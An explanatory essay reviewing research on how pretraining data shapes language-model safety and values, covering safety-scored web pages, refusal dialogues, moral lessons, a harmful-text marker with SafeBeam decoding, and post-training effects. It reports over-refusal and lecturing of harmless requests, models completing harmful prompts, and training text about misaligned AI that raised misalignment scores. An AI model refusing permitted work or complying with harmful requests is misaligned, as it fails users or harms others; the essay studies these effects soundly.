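In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web pages for safety, much as Hugging Face had graded them for educational value. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample of FineWeb from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers trained a classifier on those scores. They also had Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter assistant model, score pages directly. The researchers gave each page the higher of the two scores because they would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one.

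They then had language models write new text based on the unsafe pages:

| Safety score | Examples from the grading prompt | New text made from the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | None |
| 1 to 3 | Mild swearing, minor insults, brief mentions of religion or politics, stereotypes about groups | An explanation for middle-school students |
| 4 and 5 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, threats, instructions for crimes | A dialogue in which an assistant refuses a request, then a moral lesson based on the dialogue |

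The explanations take forms such as a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a podcast or a talk between parent and child. The prompts require the model to keep the original's ideas, explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even when quoted alone. This produced about 100 billion tokens.

One of the paper's examples rewrites a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, as a conversation between a parent and a child. The caption describes with detachment how the bodies of the three Black victims appear in the picture, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, the child asks about the picture and the parent gives an explicit moral lesson, explaining that some people "did very hurtful things to others" because of racism and a lack of respect. The part of the conversation printed in the paper leaves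 out Duluth, the year and the souvenirs, and adds trees that the caption doesn't mention.

In the refusal dialogues, a user asks for something harmful. The assistant declines without judging the person, explains the problem and may suggest an alternative. To make the lessons, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct turned these dialogues into short web articles in the third person, keeping the ethical message of the refusal. Maini and colleagues call this set Moral Education. An article of this kind might read like this invented one:

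> Respecting other people's property includes not taking a bicycle without permission, because this harms its owner, who may need it to get to work. People who can't afford a bicycle can look for a local lending scheme.

The text reads much like an encyclopedia, but its content is a school lesson. The moral view comes from the assistant in the dialogue, so this method passes one model's stance to another quite directly.

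The last step inserts a special marker at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text. Because the marker never appears in safe text, the trained model gives it a higher probability when a passage turns harmful. A search procedure called SafeBeam tracks several possible continuations at once and, at every step, drops the half most likely to be followed by the marker.

### What each step contributed

The baseline model had already trained on upweighted educational text. Maini and colleagues describe its data as "raw", but it was the mixture used to train Hugging Face's SmolLM models: FineWeb-Edu, Cosmopedia's synthetic textbooks, mathematics and programming questions. This 1.7-billion-parameter base model still completed 44% of harmful prompts in a harmful way, compared with 11% for the model trained with the new methods. The experiment doesn't show whether educational filtering and synthetic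 textbooks had lowered the baseline's rate, because it included no model trained on unfiltered web text.

The researchers then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, they trained them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The problems are harmless, but training on this kind of data is known to weaken a model's refusals. The paper's main result, a fall in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from this stage. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier.

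| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Original mixture | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages + explanations | 33.6% |
| Safe pages + explanations + refusals | 25.1% |
| Safe pages + explanations + refusals + Moral Education | 20.0% |
| All of these + marked unsafe text | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that moral education brought the largest gain. Adding the lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the explanations. The lessons' separate effect is unclear, because they were added last of the three, when there was less left to gain, and no model was trained on them alone. But the marker clearly lowered the rate more than the lessons did, from 20.0% to 8.4%. Using the marker only during instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining,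 left the rate at about 30%.

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Another possible reason is that even a brief mention of religion, politics or a controversial topic can raise a page's score to 2 under the grading prompt, so the safest pages probably contain less moral argument of any kind, including arguments against doing harm.

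The safety gains came with almost no change in general ability. The average over nine benchmarks was 42.8% for the original mixture and 42.9% for the mixture with explanations, refusals and lessons.

### Needless refusals and lectures

A model trained on refusals and moral lessons might refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing time at an airport. The evidence is mixed. Maini and colleagues concede in their introduction that needless refusals cause a modest loss of helpfulness, but their results show no such loss on 300 harmless requests, and one figure shows the new model being more helpful than the baseline.

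A follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the extra refusals of ordinary requests come from SafeBeam. With standard sampling, models that had seen the new text from early in pretraining complied with these requests slightly more often than models that saw it late or never, but with SafeBeam they refused slightly more often.

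Neither study measured lecturing. The judge in both counted an on-topic attempt to answer as helpful, so a recipe that opened with a paragraph on the ethics of eating meat could still have counted as helpful. Attack success rates don't measure moral stance either, because a model can refuse to explain how to steal a bicycle and still describe theft in a detached way. The previous section's prompts about a man who took a bicycle and a man who repaired one would show whether the lessons had changed the model's default. They would be particularly useful here because this method adds moral lessons.

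### When to add the lessons

Sam and colleagues used the same kinds of text but varied when they were introduced. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. Some got the explanations, refusals and lessons from the start. Others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the run, or for all of it. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate:

| How the model generates text | Base model | After instruction tuning | After mathematics training |
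|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% | 20% or 60% | about 20% |
| SafeBeam | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Among the base models, the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe with ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. They also hypothesize that SafeBeam benefits from as much training as possible on the link between the marker and harmful text, because it depends on that link being reliable.

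Starting earlier also meant using more synthetic text in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text didn't consistently produce a safer model, which suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation. Their error bars come from sampling answers five times, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models were pretrained again.

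The study doesn't show whether a short final phase of moral lessons would be enough. Its latest switch to the new text came 60% of the way through training, whereas Blakeney and colleagues got their benchmark gains by changing the mixture for only the last 10% or 20%. Switching at 80% or 90% would be a natural next test and would take much less compute.

### Stories about AI, and a case for keeping toxic text

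Besides moral lessons, a developer might add text about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of such text. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

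This is stronger evidence about upweighting than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers deliberately changed the amount of one kind of text. But it concerns the text's content rather than an encyclopedic or educational register. An educational filter may still have a similar side effect, since it probably removes a lot of science fiction and forum talk about dangerous machines. The lack of such text could also help explain why phi-1.5, which trained mostly on synthetic lessons, wrote a peaceful story about a self-aware AI while Falcon-7B wrote a murderous one. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

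*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for keeping some toxic text in pretraining data. The researchers trained a series of models on increasing amounts of it. Models trained on more toxic text were better at recognizing toxicity. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering toxic text out of either C4 or The Pile makes models worse at recognizing it. In the models trained on more toxic text, the internal representation of toxicity also overlapped less with those of other concepts, which should make it easier to steer a model away from toxic writing without affecting the rest of its output.

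At first, the models trained on toxic text wrote more of it. But when the researchers then applied detoxification methods, these models were easier to correct. With too much toxic text, the models became harder to steer again. The study tested only toxicity, so it is unclear whether other traits would follow the same pattern.

This finding and the result for safe pages in *Safety Pretraining* together give reason to be careful about judging a data mixture by the base model alone. A base model that sounds calmer because it was trained mostly on encyclopedic prose could be harder to correct later than one trained on some abusive text. How far this applies to FineWeb-Edu is unknown.

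### The case that post-training decides

The pretraining mixture may matter little for the finished product, because post-training may set an assistant's tone and values whatever the mixture was. *Safety Pretraining* offers some support for this view. After instruction tuning with safety examples, all of its models had attack success rates that Maini and colleagues describe as near zero. That description may be generous, since they also write that later mathematics training nearly quadrupled the baseline's rate, which implies a rate of about 10% before that training. Even so, the large differences between the base models had mostly disappeared after instruction tuning.

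Post-training can also produce different values from the same data. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how much a model's values changed during post-training and when. Using a synthetic preference dataset in which they controlled the values, they found that different training algorithms led to different values even when the preference data stayed the same. A developer could therefore change a model's values without changing its pretraining data. But the study follows models that have already been pretrained, so it can't show that the pretraining mixture has no influence.

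The evidence is clearer for tone. Reinhart and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts and asked for 500 more. They then counted 66 of Biber's linguistic features in the results. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models differed from human writers in two main ways:

- They used present participial clauses, such as "reaching for the lock" in "Reaching for the lock, she stopped", two to five times as often.
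- They used nominalizations, which turn verbs or adjectives into nouns ("the removal of the lock"), 1.5 to 2 times as often.

The Llama base models came closer to human style than their instruction-tuned versions did. A classifier that had to identify whether a text came from a human or from one of six models was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

Nominalizations are typical of dense, informational prose. Post-training may therefore push a model in the same direction as encyclopedic pretraining text. If so, a user can't tell which stage gave an assistant its encyclopedic tone. Post-training can also make texts more alike. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites work by Padmakumar and He, who found that training on human feedback reduced the variety of models' vocabulary. It also reports that there has been little research on how post-training affects variety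 in grammar.

### What the base model can pass on

There is a mathematical reason to expect some influence from the base model to remain. In a common form of post-training, the model learns to produce answers that score highly while staying close to the model it started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* gives the ideal result, which in words is:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

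The reward is the answer's score, β sets how strongly the scores count, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers, post-training therefore multiplies the old odds between them by a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards.

Suppose two base models continue a story about theft either by calling it wrong or by staying neutral. Model A calls it wrong 50% of the time and model B 20%, so the odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Both then go through the same post-training:

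| Effect of the reward on the odds of calling theft wrong | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (× 1) | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Moderate (× 20) | 95% | 83% | 12 points |
| Strong (× 1,000) | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.3 points |

In this invented case, post-training hides the difference between the mixtures where the reward strongly favors one answer, and preserves it where the reward scores the answers equally. Preference data usually contains many examples involving insults and dangerous instructions. It may contain far fewer that bear on whether a story should condemn a thief in passing, so the mixture might matter more there. Real training only approximates the formula, and the "old" model has often already been through instruction tuning.

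The reward can also depend on the base model. Developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model on people's preferences. Researchers compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based ones gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The untuned Llama and Gemma base models differed in the same way.

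They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preferences. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. About 100,000 pairs were enough to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both. Other developers' reward models, trained on more than 630,000 pairs, also kept a large gap, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

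So the base model can affect values even when the preference data is the same. But the pretraining mixture may not be the cause, since Llama and Gemma differ in size, design and training procedure as well as data. The new reward models also started from each company's instruction-tuned version, although the match with the untuned models suggests that the difference predates instruction tuning. The paper also concedes that post-training handles style, tone and harmful content effectively, so it is better evidence against the objection about values than the one about tone.

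### Moral distinctions in base models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examines the internal activity of seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of the five values in moral foundations theory, the researchers averaged a model's activity on short scenarios about that value and subtracted its average activity on other scenarios. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space for each value. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labeled with that value lay further along its direction than other posts did.

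The directions separated all five values in all seven base models, though sometimes weakly. The paper reports a separation score above 0.55 in every case, which is a low bar, since guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Pushing a model's activity along one of the directions changed its answers on a moral questionnaire, so the directions are more than a by-product.

Post-training strengthened the care distinction in Llama 3.1 8B and the purity distinction in Mistral 7B, but weakened all five of these distinctions in Qwen2.5 7B. They hardly changed in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

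The study provides little evidence about upweighting, because it didn't compare versions of the same base model trained on different amounts of encyclopedic text. All seven models could have learned the moral distinctions from forum arguments, novels, encyclopedia articles or a mixture of them. A model can also recognize a moral distinction without taking a stance.

*One Model, Many Morals* examines the training text more directly, by matching phrases from 26,382 of OLMo 2's English answers to moral questions with documents in its training data. More than 90% of the matching documents came from DCLM's filtered web collection. By stage of training, 96.4% came from the main part of pretraining, 0.8% from the selected mixture used in mid-training, and 2.8% from post-training.

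Only about 3% of the words in the answers were part of a phrase that matched the training data, and most of these were in the reasoning, not the final decisions. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with it about equally. The model therefore wasn't copying its moral judgements from particular pages. The researchers caution against reading the matches as causes.

The percentages would be more useful alongside each source's share of all the training text and the same percentages for the model's answers to questions with no moral content. If encyclopedia articles matched moral answers more often than they matched answers about cooking, that would suggest the model learned its moral vocabulary from those articles. Proving it would require retraining the model with fewer of them.

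### What to compare before and after post-training

To find out how much of the mixture's effect survives, a developer needs to apply identical post-training to two base models that differ only in their mixture. The FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models are suitable again because they are small enough to tune with little compute. The developer should measure both models before post-training, after it, and after some further training on harmless data such as mathematics problems. *Safety Pretraining* shows why the last measurement matters, because its models looked alike after instruction tuning but differed after further training.

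These invented results show the share of texts that moralize:

| Stage | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18% | 26% | 8 points |
| After post-training | 39% | 41% | 2 points |
| After further training on mathematics | 27% | 33% | 6 points |

Here post-training raises both rates and removes three quarters of the gap, but most of the gap returns later, so post-training had hidden the effect of the mixture without erasing it. With 50 continuations for each of 120 openings, as in the test of moral stance, the standard error at these higher rates would be about 1.7 points. The 2-point gap after post-training could then easily be due to chance, and the developer would need more openings to tell whether any of the effect had survived at that stage.

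If the developer gives the base models story openings and the assistants questions, any difference between stages could come from the change of format. The assistants should therefore get the same bare openings as the base models, as well as requests such as "Write a short story about a man who took a bicycle."

Bhatia and colleagues found that the post-training algorithm affects the outcome, so testing one recipe isn't enough to tell whether the pretraining mixture matters. A second algorithm, and a second run with several times as much preference data, would show whether the gap depends on the algorithm or the amount of data. The reward model should start from the same base model in every run. Otherwise the FineWeb-Edu assistant might differ because its reward model had also learned from FineWeb-Edu.

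A model's average moralizing rate might not show how much variety its writing loses in post-training. Milička and colleagues warn that model-written text can match the average style of human writing and still be too uniform to imitate it well. Suppose that before post-training the FineWeb model writes some angry stories and some sermons, while the FineWeb-Edu model writes mostly calm explanations. If both assistants write only calm explanations afterwards, the FineWeb model has lost much more variety. The developer should report how much texts vary as well as how often they moralize.

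For harmless requests, the developer should count lectures separately from refusals. If a user asks how to pick the lock on their own bicycle, an assistant might explain how, but only after a paragraph on why theft is wrong. A refusal test would count that answer as compliance and miss the lecture, which the user would notice at once.
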